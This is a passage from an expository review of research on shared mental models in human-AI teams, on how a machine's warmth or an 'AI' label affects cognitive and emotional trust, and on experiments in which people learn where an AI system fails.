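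Team members can have accurate mental models without each knowing everything. The drone pilot should know what the operator can and cannot see in a thermal image, but she need not be able to read one herself. Nancy Cooke, who developed many of the measures in this field, distinguished tests of what members know about their own role from tests of what they know about the others' roles. In a 1998 study of teams ranging from avionics troubleshooters to undergraduates, she found that knowledge of the others' roles tended to grow with time, and that teams performed better as it grew.

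### How researchers elicit and score a model

Nobody can observe a mental model directly, so researchers infer it from what people say or do. A common method is to ask people how closely concepts are related. Lim and Klein (2006), in *Team mental models and team performance*, gave soldiers 14 statements about their team's equipment and procedures, such as "Team members conduct routine maintenance of their equipment and weapons in the field". The soldiers rated each of the 91 pairs of statements from 1 (unrelated) to 7 (highly related). They then did the same for 14 statements about how the team worked together.

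A program called Pathfinder turned each soldier's ratings into a network, with links between closely related statements. The similarity of two networks is the number of links they share divided by the number of links that appear in either. A team's similarity score is the average over all pairs of members. To measure accuracy, Lim and Klein compared each soldier's network with the average network of three experienced captains and averaged the results.

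The calculation is easy to follow with four concepts and the drone crew. The ratings here are invented:

| Pair of concepts | Pilot | Operator | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoon sun and false sightings | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Afternoon sun and flying height | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Afternoon sun and wind | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| False sightings and flying height | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| False sightings and wind | 1 | 1 | 1 |
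| Flying height and wind | 7 | 3 | 6 |

If a rating of 5 or more counts as a link, which is a simpler rule than Pathfinder's own, the pilot has three links and the operator has two. They share two of the three links that appear in either network, so their similarity is 2/3, or 0.67. The pilot and the expert share two of four links, so the pilot's accuracy is 0.50. The operator and the expert share one of four, so the operator's accuracy is 0.25. The crew's accuracy is the average of the two, about 0.38.

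If the operator then learns that the wind is stronger higher up and raises the last rating to 6, the two networks become identical. Similarity rises to 1.00, but accuracy rises only to 0.50, and neither crew member connects afternoon sun with false sightings. That missing link marks the camera's error boundary, but the score weights it the same as any other link.

In concept mapping, people arrange the material themselves, for instance by sorting cards into groups or putting actions in order. In a 2000 laboratory study, each participant set out the ideal sequence of actions for themselves and each teammate. Lim and Klein judged this method too demanding for larger teams with varied and unpredictable tasks.

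In a prediction test, researchers ask what will happen next or what a teammate can do, sometimes pausing a simulation to do so, and count matching or correct answers. According to Andrews and colleagues, most authors agree that it is best to measure the expectations a model produces, because those expectations are what should improve teamwork. But a person with a correct model can still make a wrong prediction. For example, a co-pilot who knows the procedures may fail to predict the next instruction from air traffic control because of a missed radio message.

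All these methods depend on the researcher asking about the right things. If nobody had put afternoon sun on the list, the drone crew's scores would not have shown the gap. Relatedness ratings also leave out causes, because a person can rate sun and false sightings as closely related without knowing why. The questions may also change the model. Andrews and colleagues point out that asking operators how trustworthy an AI system is may make them more sceptical of it.

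### Do teams with shared models perform better?

In *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance*, Mathieu, Heffner and colleagues (2000) had 56 pairs of undergraduates fly simulated combat missions on a personal computer. Pairs with more similar models of either the task or the team later worked together better and performed better. After the researchers controlled for how well a pair worked together, similarity no longer predicted performance. This fits the theory that shared models help by improving coordination. However, the researchers measured similarity rather than assigning it, so quick learning may explain both the similar models and the better performance.

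Lim and Klein tested the idea outside the laboratory, with 71 new combat teams in the Singapore Army. The army had assigned the soldiers to teams at random. They completed the ratings ten weeks after the teams formed, and three weeks later assessors scored each team on six tasks in the jungle, such as laying an ambush and evacuating the injured. Performance correlated 0.29 with the similarity of members' taskwork models and 0.21 with the similarity of their teamwork models. For the accuracy of the models, the correlations were 0.42 and 0.23. The average similarity score was only 0.20, so even in good teams, most of the links in members' models differed.

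Lim and Klein also expected similarity to help more when the models were accurate, but they found no such effect. A 2005 laboratory study did find it for teamwork models. The question is hard to settle because members whose models all match the expert's must also have models that match one another, so accuracy and similarity rise together (they correlated at 0.57 for taskwork). Few teams therefore have similar but very inaccurate models, and Lim and Klein's 71 teams may have been too few to show how much the performance of such teams suffers. Earlier studies also disagreed about whether accuracy predicts performance.

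DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010), in *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models*, pooled 23 studies of about 1,500 teams. After correction for measurement error, the similarity of members' mental models had a moderate correlation of 0.33 with team performance, accounting for about 11% of the variation between teams. Its correlation with team process (activities such as planning, coordinating and backing one another up) was lower, at 0.22, and varied widely between studies. They left out studies that only compared members with an expert, so these figures concern agreement between members, not accuracy.

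The results depended on how researchers had measured the models:

| How researchers elicited the models | Correlation with team process | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|---|
| Relatedness ratings | 0.27 (6 studies) | 0.23 (9 studies) |
| Concept maps and card sorting | 0.17 (3 studies) | 0.31 (6 studies) |
| Questionnaires with rating scales | −0.05 (5 studies) | 0.39 (6 studies) |

*Corrected correlations from DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus.*

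Questionnaires record what people think about separate points, while the other two methods also record how they connect those points. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus concluded that only agreement about the connections predicts how well a team works together. Yet agreement measured by questionnaire has the highest correlation with performance and no relationship with coordination, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that shared models improve performance through coordination. Agreement on a questionnaire may reflect something else, such as good training. But each figure comes from only a handful of studies, and DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus warned against reading much into comparisons between particular methods.

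### A machine in the team

Suppose image-recognition software replaces the camera operator and flags warm spots that may be people. The software's error boundary then becomes part of the pilot's model of her teammate as well as her model of the equipment, because she has to predict what the software will flag, what it will miss and when she will have to step in. She can learn this from training or from experience of its mistakes, and experimenters have studied how well people learn it.

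According to the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), written by a US expert committee on military uses of AI, a human-AI team can outperform its members only if the person can understand and predict the system's behaviour, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions with its input, and control it in time. A good mental model helps with each of these, but prediction depends on it most directly.

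Andrews and colleagues argue that the machine also needs a model of the person. Most AI systems have some form of task model but no model of the people who use them. The review describes several ways to add one. A system can estimate a person's workload from their heart rate or from how well they keep up a simple side task. It can track what the person has seen and therefore probably believes. It can also infer a person's goals by watching them work, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. With such a model, the drone software could hold back its weakest sightings while the pilot struggles with a gust of wind, and repeat a strong one that she has not noticed. However, most of these models treat people as interchangeable, so they would not capture what is particular to this pilot.

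Accuracy also matters more relative to similarity when one teammate is a machine. Two people can each adjust until they agree, but much of a machine's behaviour may be fixed. If the software always reports sightings in order of confidence, the pilot is wrong to expect them in order of distance. Andrews and colleagues note that in such cases the question is how accurately the person understands the machine.

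Today's language models are more flexible than most systems of 2022 because users can give them new instructions in ordinary words. But giving an AI agent all of a team's documents does not by itself give it a shared mental model. In *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026) draw on studies of two research teams and their own work with AI agents at Microsoft to describe how goals and plans can stay in a team's files after their significance has changed. A search plan may still give the east slope priority after the pilot has heard that someone saw the hiker in the west, and an agent that follows the file will search the wrong slope.

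People usually catch such problems by asking and checking. In a 2011 study of business simulations, teams that argued through their differences developed more similar mental models. Lindley and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which language models did less than people to confirm their understanding, and a 2026 study in which extra context files raised the cost of running agents without generally improving their success. Lindley and colleagues present few cases of their own and have not tested their framework, but these findings support the view that access to the same information is not enough.

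### Can a machine share a mental model?

In psychology, a mental model is part of a person's long-term knowledge. Image-recognition software has numerical parameters, none of which need correspond to what the pilot means by a rock or a hiker, so the machine arguably has no mental model for her to share. Lindley and colleagues avoid this problem by distinguishing between human mental models, machine representations and compatible actions. When they write that an agent "understands" something, they mean only the representations it keeps and the actions it produces.

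Catholijn Jonker and colleagues had offered a reply in 2010, defining two models as shared to the extent that they produce the same answers to questions about the task and the team, regardless of how they produce them. Andrews and colleagues likewise count as shared the parts of the two models that lead to equivalent predictions. Both definitions preserve the purpose of the original theory, in which shared models help because they let team members predict one another. They also mean that a machine cannot have a shared model on its own. Andrews and colleagues criticise two robotics projects for describing the shared model as something inside the robot, since nobody had compared the robot's knowledge with a person's.

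The definition also makes the claim testable. Researchers could ask the pilot to predict which of fifty images the software will flag, have the software predict which flags she will act on, and compare both sets of predictions with what happens. By 2022, however, Andrews and colleagues had found no experiment that measured the models of both the person and the machine. In a 2018 study of people working with virtual characters, participants only rated how well they and the character understood each other. Measuring the machine's model was difficult partly because most systems could not answer a questionnaire or an interview. Language models can now do both, but their descriptions of themselves may not match their behaviour, so researchers would still need to compare the two.

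Matching predictions are enough for teammates to coordinate in conditions like the test, but they are weaker evidence about new conditions, because the machine may have reached the same answers for different reasons. Two operators with the same training who agree on fifty images will probably agree on the next one, but the software may have learned any pattern that worked in its training images. If the people in those images were mostly standing, it could match the pilot's judgement on every practice image and then miss a hiker who is lying down.

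A related dispute is whether to call a machine a teammate. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argued in 2021 that the word misleads users about what a machine can do, and proposed terms such as "supertools" that make clear who is in control. The National Academies committee replied that military teams already include animals, that team members need not be equal in ability or authority, and that thinking in terms of teams leads designers to consider what the machine and the person need from each other. These are good reasons for designers to use the word, but they do not answer Shneiderman's concern about users, which is partly an empirical question. The 2018 study of virtual characters gives that concern some support, since the characters' appearance led people to expect human-like behaviour.

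### Deciding who should act

Someone or something also has to decide whether the person or the machine handles each case. Nalisnick and colleagues proved that this decider must be able to identify which cases each handles better. The more finely the person's skill varies from case to case, the more finely the decider has to group the cases. A decider that tracked the person's knowledge closely enough might make the person unnecessary.

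The decider cannot gain this knowledge when the person uses information that the decider cannot observe. Suppose a program decides whether the pilot or the image-recognition software should judge each warm spot. On one type of image, the software is right 80% of the time. The pilot is right 95% of the time when a ranger has phoned to tell her where sheep are grazing, and 55% of the time otherwise. A ranger has phoned in half of these cases, but the program has no record of the calls.

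The program can at best learn the pilot's average on these images, which is 75%. The software is right on 80%, so the program gives it every image. A decider who knew which images a ranger had phoned about would give those to the pilot and the rest to the software, and would get 87.5% right, the average of 95% and 80%. More data of the same kind cannot close this gap, because the images don't show whether a ranger has phoned. The gap would disappear only if the hidden information never changed who was better. If the pilot were right 85% of the time even without a call, the program would give her every image and lose nothing.

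Nalisnick and colleagues suggest combining the two answers in such cases instead of choosing who answers, because the person's answer carries some of the hidden information. They tested one way of doing this on images of skin lesions, using computer models to simulate the human expert. When the simulated expert knew only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location, the combined answer was best with the best-calibrated image model. When the expert and the model saw the same image, better calibration did not reliably improve the combined answer, because the method could count the same evidence twice. These results favour teams whose members know different things, although real experts' answers may be harder to combine with a model's than simulated ones.

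The pilot could also decide for herself, since she knows whether a ranger has phoned. To do so, she would need to know that the software is right 80% of the time on this type of image, and that she is right only 55% of the time without a call.

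## Experiments that separate cognitive from emotional trust in machines

Knowing how often the software is right helps the pilot only if she bases her trust on that knowledge. If the software greeted her by name and congratulated her on every find, she might grow fond of it and rely on it more than its record justifies. Experimenters have studied this by telling people a teammate is an AI, and by varying how warm or competent a chatbot or robot seems.

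### One teammate under two labels

Georganta and Ulfert (2024), in *My colleague is an AI! Trust differences between AI and human teammates*, asked whether people trust a new teammate less if they think it is an AI. Their 127 participants, mostly students, imagined being the marketing expert in a five-person team planning an author's book tour. The team's data analyst then left, and participants read a profile of the replacement. The profile described a "data analyst AI agent" for 59 participants and a "data analyst" for the other 68, but was otherwise the same.

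Participants rated the newcomer from 1 to 5 on three cognitive and three emotional items from McAllister's trust scale. Cognitive trust averaged 4.24 for the AI and 4.28 for the human, a difference that chance could easily explain. Emotional trust averaged 3.58 for the AI and 4.02 for the human, a statistically significant difference of about half a standard deviation.

The similar cognitive ratings are not surprising, because participants could judge the newcomer's work only from the information in the profile, and both profiles listed the same skills. The emotional items included being able to talk freely about difficulties and knowing that the newcomer will want to listen. Someone who doubts that software can want anything will give the AI a low score regardless of how they feel about it, which is the old problem of whether these items measure feelings or beliefs.

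Georganta and Ulfert also tried to measure trusting behaviour. In two situations, participants chose one of three ways for the team to proceed. For example, letting a supervisor hand out the tasks counted as low trust, and deciding together counted as high trust. Choices did not differ between the groups, but this is poor evidence that people would rely on an AI as readily as on a human. The choices concerned the whole team rather than the analyst, and they barely correlated with cognitive trust (−0.07) or emotional trust (−0.10).

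### Pairs and trios

Georganta and Ulfert's *Would you trust an AI team member?* (2024) reports two larger experiments in which teams chose features for a fitness app by text chat. Each member held facts that the others lacked, so a team had to share information to choose well. No AI took part, but in about half the teams, the other members believed that the "software developer" was an AI. Every developer took a short tutorial in writing like a chatbot, with advice such as sticking to facts and avoiding emotions, so that the teams would differ only in whether the developer was labeled an AI.

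In the 247 pairs, designers had significantly less cognitive trust in an AI developer than in a human one, but about the same emotional trust, which reversed the results for the imagined teammate. In the 106 trios, neither difference was significant.

| Experiment | Cognitive trust: AI / human | Gap in standard deviations | Emotional trust: AI / human | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
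| Imagined teammate (127 people) | 4.24 / 4.28 | 0.1 | 3.58 / 4.02 | 0.5 |
| Chat in pairs (247 teams) | 3.95 / 4.25 | 0.4 | 3.40 / 3.51 | 0.1 |
| Chat in trios (106 teams) | 3.93 / 3.95 | 0.0 | 3.21 / 3.44 | 0.3 |

*Average ratings from 1 to 5 in the experiments by Georganta and Ulfert. The gaps in standard deviations follow from their figures.*

Georganta and Ulfert suggest that team size might matter because the difference between human and machine stands out in a pair, so the person struggles to see the two of them as one group. In pairs, designers who worked with a supposed AI did identify less with their team than those who worked with a human (4.66 against 5.23 on a seven-point scale), while in trios the two kinds of team scored almost the same (5.30 and 5.28). Team size might also matter because the supposed AI held half of the team's special facts in a pair but only a third in a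 trio, so its competence may have mattered less to each of the others in a trio.

However, the evidence that team size mattered is weak. The gap in cognitive trust was 0.30 points in pairs and 0.02 in trios, and these gaps differ by about 1.8 standard errors, slightly below the usual threshold of 2. The gap in emotional trust was larger in trios than in pairs. Georganta and Ulfert had planned to analyse the pairs with one combined trust score and compared the two kinds of trust only as an exploratory step. Their figures for emotional trust in pairs also conflict. The comparison of averages shows no significant difference, but the confidence interval in their table of correlations (−0.27 to −0.02) implies that emotional trust was lower for the AI.

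The AI label probably also changed the conversation itself. All the designers were human, but developers who posed as an AI trusted their designers less than other developers did, both cognitively (3.92 against 4.17) and emotionally (3.29 against 3.59). Designers may have written more curtly to a supposed machine, or playing a machine may have made the developers feel more distant. The designers' lower cognitive trust may therefore be partly a response to a worse conversation.

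Averaging the three experiments, weighted by precision, gives a gap of about 0.2 standard deviations for cognitive trust and 0.3 for emotional trust. The label "AI" therefore seems to lower both kinds of trust slightly, and there is no firm reason to think it mainly lowers emotional trust. Because no machine was involved, this is evidence about what people expect of an AI teammate, not about how they respond to its behavior.

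### Warm and competent answers from a chatbot

A label changes many assumptions at once. To isolate warmth, Shang, Hsieh and Shah (2024), in *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively*, varied what an AI assistant wrote. They first developed a trust questionnaire, starting with 33 pairs of opposite adjectives drawn from older trust scales. 151 people used the pairs to rate human and AI assistants in short written scenarios, such as a medical diagnosis or a ride in a self-driving taxi.

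Factor analysis led them to drop six pairs that did not clearly belong to one kind of trust, including "insincere–sincere" and "harmful–well-intentioned". Of the remaining 27, 18 measure cognitive trust (for example "unreliable–reliable") and nine measure emotional trust (for example "ignoring–caring"). The two factors correlated at 0.78, about as high as in surveys of colleagues. Like the items in Malle and Ullman's robot questionnaire, all 27 describe the machine, so the emotional part measures how warm the machine seems rather than what the user feels.

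In the main experiment, 168 people each read two conversations written by ChatGPT, one about a Wi-Fi problem and one about a conflict between people. Shang and colleagues had prompted ChatGPT to write versions that would inspire high or low cognitive trust and high or low emotional trust, which gave four combinations. Participants then rated their general trust in the assistant from 1 to 7. Compared with the assistant that was low in both qualities, the others gained the following number of points:

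| | Less competent | More competent |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | 0 | 2.73 |
| Warm | 1.68 | 2.68 |

*Gain in general trust, calculated from the regression by Shang and colleagues.*

Warmth and competence each raised trust on their own. Together they added 2.68 points, far less than the 4.41-point sum of their separate gains and no more than competence alone. Warmth therefore raised trust only in the less competent assistant. The more competent assistant scored 2.73 points higher than the less competent one when both were cold, but only 1.00 point higher when both were warm. This matters for calibration because a warm manner removed almost two-thirds of the difference that competence made, and so gave trust poorer resolution.

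One explanation is that warmth makes a weak assistant seem more competent. When Shang and colleagues added the questionnaire scores to the analysis, the interaction between warmth and competence disappeared, as it would if the scores already reflected this effect. A smaller test, in which 44 people compared two chatbots' replies to a lonely user, suggests the same. The warmer replies raised emotional trust by 0.95 points on a seven-point scale, but they also raised cognitive trust by 0.80. Some of the increase in cognitive trust is reasonable, because a caring reply to a lonely person is a better reply, but it would be less reasonable if the user had a Wi-Fi problem. The rating scale could also have contributed to the interaction, since people who already trusted the competent assistant had less room to raise their score.

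Cognitive trust usually predicted general trust better than emotional trust did. In the main experiment, each extra point of cognitive trust was associated with 0.87 more points of general trust, and each extra point of emotional trust with 0.38 more. In the development study, the figures were 0.88 and 0.25. In the test with the lonely user, they were nearly equal, at 0.55 and 0.49. What people want from the assistant probably affects how much each kind of trust counts. The wording of the question may matter too, because the development study asked how much people trusted the assistant to provide the "guidance and service" they needed, which is mostly a question about competence.

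Participants only read the conversations and made no decisions, so these results concern attitudes, not reliance. The ChatGPT models of the time are also several generations old. Today's models can probably write more convincingly in a warm style, but it is unclear whether that would increase the effect on trust.

### An attentive robot that makes mistakes

Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, tested warmth and competence with a robot that people had to work with. Eighty students each took turns with a robotic dog to search an outdoor area for ten cubes, five of which carried symbols needed to decode a short message. A hidden researcher controlled the dog.

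The competent dog found useful cubes, while the incompetent one found only one useful cube and otherwise came back with nothing or with useless ones. Manor and colleagues varied attentiveness separately. During the student's turn, the attentive dog followed closely, hopped about when the student found a useful cube, and shook and lowered its head when the cube was useless. The inattentive dog stayed away and did not react.

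The student and the dog then did nine reasoning puzzles, each with four possible answers. The dog stood next to the answer it recommended, and then the student answered. The dog was right on the first three puzzles, which were easy, and wrong on five of the other six. The students knew that the dog was still learning and might make mistakes, but nobody told them which answers were correct. Manor and colleagues counted how often each student chose the same wrong answer as the dog, and then asked the students about trust.

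Attentiveness kept reported trust high despite errors. Students had about the same cognitive trust in the competent dog whether or not it was attentive. They trusted the incompetent dog about as much when it was attentive, but much less when it was inattentive. Partial eta squared, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of variation a factor explains once the other factors' effects are set aside. For cognitive trust, the reported statistics imply values of 0.31 for attentiveness, 0.08 for competence and 0.15 for their interaction. Attentiveness therefore affected cognitive trust more than competence did, even though this kind of trust is supposed to be based on evidence.

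The students noticed the errors, rating the competent dogs at 7.0 on a nine-point competence scale and the incompetent ones at 5.5. In interviews, 68% of those who had worked with the attentive but incompetent dog expressed high trust in it, compared with 30% for the inattentive and incompetent one. Some forgave the attentive dog's mistakes because they made mistakes themselves. Others took its attentiveness as a sign of ability. One said, "It sensed me, it shows how sophisticated it is."

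That inference had some basis, because the attentive dog celebrated useful cubes and showed disappointment at useless ones, which suggested that it could tell them apart. Its behaviour therefore gave students some evidence of competence as well as warmth. A dog that followed the student but reacted the same way to every cube would have better separated warmth from competence.

The effect on behaviour was weaker. Students who had worked with the incompetent dog copied more of its wrong answers if it had been attentive, but the result was only just significant (p = 0.05), and the interaction had a partial eta squared of about 0.06. Neither attentiveness nor competence had a significant effect overall. Copying is an imperfect measure, because a student who guesses wrongly among four answers will match the dog's wrong answer one time in three. These chance matches should be about equally common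 in every group, so they do not explain the difference, but they add noise to an experiment with only about 20 students per group.

Students followed the competent dog's wrong answers about as often as the attentive, incompetent dog's. Being good at finding cubes does not mean a dog is good at abstract puzzles. Trust that carries over between such different tasks has low functional specificity, so a good record can mislead people, just as a friendly manner can.

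### Team building and human-like design

*The Trust Project* (Rivers, Lohani and colleagues, 2016), a study for the US Air Force, tested whether forming a relationship with a robot before work begins affects reliance on it. The researchers randomly assigned 66 people to one of two introductory conversations with a virtual robot. In one, the robot talked with them about emotions and working as a team. The other was about as long but covered only information, like an ordinary briefing on what a decision aid can do.

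Participants then ranked ten items by their usefulness after an emergency landing on the moon, discussed the list with the robot, and submitted a final ranking. A similar task used simulated intelligence reports about a planned bombing. Rivers and colleagues measured reliance by how far participants moved their rankings towards the robot's. The robot rearranged each participant's initial ranking to make its own, for instance by moving their first item to fourth, so that the two rankings differed by the same amount for everyone.

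After team building, participants who trusted the robot more also relied on it more (a standardised slope of 0.60). After the briefing, trust and reliance were unrelated (0.004). The difference between the slopes was not statistically significant (p = 0.06), and judging from the reported statistics, only about 40 people were included in this analysis. Participants rated their trust after the tasks, so some may have reported trusting the robot because they had just followed it.

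If the result is real, team building made reliance depend more on trust. But Rivers and colleagues do not report that it raised average trust or reliance. They also could not test whether people relied on the robot in the right cases, because its ranking came from a fixed rule rather than knowledge of the task. One clear benefit of team building was that participants felt better able to cope with the stress of the tasks (4.20 against 3.76, a difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation).

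Designers often try to create warmth more simply, with a name, a face and a chatty style. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026) tested all three in an online experiment with 1,256 people who asked a simulated chatbot for investment advice. The chatbot had a photograph of a man or a picture of a computer, was named "David" or given a bot number, and wrote in a friendly or machine-like style. Each participant used one of the eight resulting versions.

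The design had a small effect on how human the chatbot seemed. The fully human-like version scored 0.57 points higher than the fully machine-like one on a seven-point scale. Writing style mattered most, the photograph a little, and the name not at all. But the eight versions did not differ significantly in cognitive or emotional trust.

Participants who found the chatbot more human-like did trust it more, with correlations of 0.39 for cognitive trust and 0.59 for emotional trust. Reani and colleagues conclude that a human-like style raises trust by making the chatbot seem human. The experiment does not establish that seeming human raises trust, because the researchers did not randomly assign participants to perceive the chatbot as human. Someone who was pleased with the advice may have rated the chatbot highly on human-likeness, warmth and competence.

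Still, the lack of a difference between the versions does not refute their account. In their regression, each extra point of perceived human-likeness was associated with 0.40 more points of emotional trust. If that link were entirely causal, emotional trust would differ by about 0.57 × 0.40, or 0.23 points, between the most and least human-like versions. With about 157 people per version, the standard error of that difference is about 0.13 points, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect that small. The result does make a large effect of names and photographs unlikely.

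Reani and colleagues measured how risky people thought it would be to follow a chatbot's advice, but not whether they would follow it. People with more cognitive trust in the chatbot saw less risk. Those with more emotional trust did not, and in some analyses they saw slightly more.

### Does warmth change reliance or only ratings?

The evidence that warmth changes ratings is fairly strong when the warmth comes from what a machine does or writes, and weak when it comes from a name or a picture. The evidence that warmth changes reliance comes mainly from the robotic dog, where the effect was small and barely significant. That effect fits the finding by Gill and colleagues that participants said they were somewhat more willing to rely on an incompetent colleague if they were close to them, but that was a stated intention about a human. None of these experiments followed people using a current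 AI system for weeks, which would give attachment time to grow.

Warmth also seems to make trust less accurate: people distinguished less between good and bad machines with both the chatbot conversations and the robotic dog. Whether people then make worse decisions depends on how good the machine is. Among cases where the user and the machine disagree, let *p* be the share in which the machine is right, *q* the share in which the user is right, and *f* the share in which the user gives way. If the user gives way regardless of who is right, they are correct in *q* + *f* × (*p* − *q*) of these cases.

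Suppose a friendly manner raises *f* by 20 percentage points. If the machine is right in 70% of the disagreements and the user in 20%, the user gains 10 points of accuracy. If those figures are reversed, the user loses 10 points. Warmth can therefore correct undertrust in a good machine or cause overtrust in a bad one. Shang and colleagues recommend building trust by emotional means only for systems that are already reliable and accurate.

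That advice is harder to follow when a system is reliable at some tasks and poor at others. A coding assistant may be just as friendly when it writes a routine test as when it gets encryption code wrong. Its manner doesn't show the programmer where it is likely to make mistakes, and relying on it more for every task would help with the test but make the encryption less safe. To find out whether warmth has this effect, experimenters would need to compare warm and cold versions of the same system, counting separately how often people accept right and wrong advice. Manor and colleagues counted only the wrong answers, so their results cannot show whether students who liked the dog had become less discerning or just more willing to agree with it.

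## Experiments on learning where a machine fails

A programmer could use a coding assistant's record to learn where its code is likely to be wrong. They would have to notice which tasks went badly, guess what those tasks had in common, and test the guess on new ones. Most experiments on this kind of learning use simulated machines so that researchers can decide exactly where the machine fails and check whether people work it out.

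### Learning from cases and feedback

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) hired people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to play a game set on an assembly line. Workers had to decide whether each passing object was defective. An AI system called Marvin recommended an answer, and the worker could either accept it or press a "compute" button to get the right answer. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and computing earned nothing. Workers saw the result after every choice.

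The game decided at random which objects counted as defective, so workers could not learn to judge the objects themselves and could score well only by learning where Marvin failed. If Marvin is right with probability *p*, accepting its answer earns 4*p* − 16(1 − *p*) cents on average, which is positive only when *p* is above 0.8. If Marvin was right 80% of the time, a worker who always accepted its answers would earn nothing, while one who knew exactly which objects it got wrong would earn 4 cents on each object it got right, or $3.20 per hundred objects.

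In one version, workers could see three features of each object, and Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. Suppose the features are size, shape and colour, each with two values, and the worker knows that Marvin fails on one combination of two values, such as small and red. There are 12 such combinations. If the first failure is on a small red circle, three remain possible: small red objects, small circles and red circles. A correct answer on a small red square rules out small red objects, and a correct answer on a large red circle rules out red circles. A perfect learner can identify the combination from one failure and two informative successes. If the objects had six features, the first failure would leave 15 possible combinations instead of three.

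Bansal and colleagues traced the choices of one worker, who learned more slowly than that. After losing money on a small red circle, the worker began to override Marvin on small red circles but still accepted its answers on small blue ones. After several more losses, the worker overrode Marvin on small blue circles too, but then mistakenly accepted an answer on a small red one. The worker began to treat all small circles alike only after that loss, and made every choice correctly from then on. Most of the mistakes came before round 45, in the first half of the game.

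This worker's early rule was too narrow because it included colour, which made no difference. A rule can also be too broad, such as a rule to override Marvin on every small object. In the game, a worker loses 16 cents for each failure a narrow rule misses, but forgoes only 4 cents for each correct answer a broad rule rejects. At work, however, a broad rule may be harder to correct, because an operator who handles all such cases by hand may never see that the machine would have been right.

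### Simple and complicated error boundaries

Bansal and colleagues then varied the error boundary, testing each version with 25 workers. Workers scored higher when a single combination of features, such as red squares, covered all of Marvin's failures than when there were two, such as red squares and small circles. Scores generally fell as the number of visible features rose. With the number of features held constant, scores were higher when the combination was more detailed. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the errors being more specific. People may therefore find one detailed exception easier to work with than two simple ones.

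They also made Marvin's failures partly random:

| Chance of error on objects that fit the pattern | Chance of error on other objects | Did workers' choices improve? | Average gain from accepting on other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | Yes | 4 cents |
| 85% | 0% | Yes | 4 cents |
| 70% | 0% | Yes | 4 cents |
| 85% | 15% | Barely | 1 cent |

*Versions of the game in Bansal and colleagues. The gains follow from the payoffs.*

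In the first three versions, the share of workers who made the best choice rose towards 100%, although more randomness made learning harder. When Marvin could also fail on objects outside the pattern, the share stayed close to 50%. Bansal and colleagues conclude that developers should prefer systems whose errors follow a clean pattern, even if those systems are slightly less accurate.

The payoffs may explain part of this result, since some workers may have understood the pattern and pressed "compute" anyway. In the last version, Marvin was right about 85% of the objects outside the pattern, just above the 80% needed to break even by accepting. Even a worker who knew the pattern perfectly would gain only 1 cent on average by accepting, and would risk losing 16.

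Bansal and colleagues also dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of workers, to remove people who were not trying. They probably removed some who tried but failed to learn, so their results may make learning look easier than it is. Seven years later, *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a paper from the annual meeting of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, noted that few studies had yet compared different patterns of AI errors.

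### When failures are rare

Marvin failed often enough for workers to learn from its failures within one game. If a machine is wrong in 2% of cases, an operator who sees 50 cases will see one failure on average, but has about a 36% chance (0.98^50) of seeing none. The operator needs to see 149 cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, and about 310 for the same chance of seeing at least three. If the machine fails in several different ways, three examples may not be enough to learn any of them.

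A record without failures is also weak evidence that a machine's error rate is lower than this. With an error rate of 0.1%, 95% of operators would see no failure in 50 cases, so many users of the two machines would have the same experience. Slides from a 2021 National Academies workshop give 0.1% as an example of a failure rate so low that the typical user never encounters a failure.

Learning also requires feedback, which at work may come late or not at all. A programmer may find out months later, or never, that generated code had a security hole. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human--AI synergy* (2025), a meta-analysis, includes ten studies that gave people feedback on their performance during the main task. Only one involved creating something, which was translated code. The others mostly involved classification or prediction, where it is easier to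 tell people immediately whether they were right.

### Letting trainees experience failures

Because failures are rare, trainers can make the machine fail on purpose. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) compared this with only warning people about failures. They trained 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded, to supervise a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. Students could check the aid by clicking to reveal tank levels, gas flows and recent trends. They also had two smaller tasks to do at the same time.

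All the students were told that the aid might fail and that they should check it. For half of them, the aid worked perfectly during training. For the others, it missed two of ten faults, and the experimenter gave them feedback on which faults they had detected. Both groups then worked with the aid for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the last.

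| | Only warned of failures | Experienced missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Checks per minute while the aid reported no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 22% | 18% |

*Results from Bahner and colleagues.*

A warning alone did little to prepare students for the first missed fault, but one real failure brought the two groups almost level. The groups were small, so 18% is only two students out of eleven. Students who had experienced missed faults had also practised finding a fault without an alarm, so they may have improved through practice as well as through lower trust in the alarm.

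The training did not help with wrong diagnoses. Both groups checked about 60% of the information they needed to verify the aid's diagnoses, and 74% of all students accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end. In a similar experiment in 2006, Manzey, Bahner and Hüper had exposed trainees to wrong diagnoses instead of missed faults. Those trainees checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not check more when the aid did not report a fault.

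Bahner and colleagues see this as good functional specificity, since students treated the alarm and the diagnosis as separate functions. The students rightly distrusted the function that had failed, but they did not check a function that could fail but had not yet. Bahner and colleagues therefore recommend that training include failures of every function.

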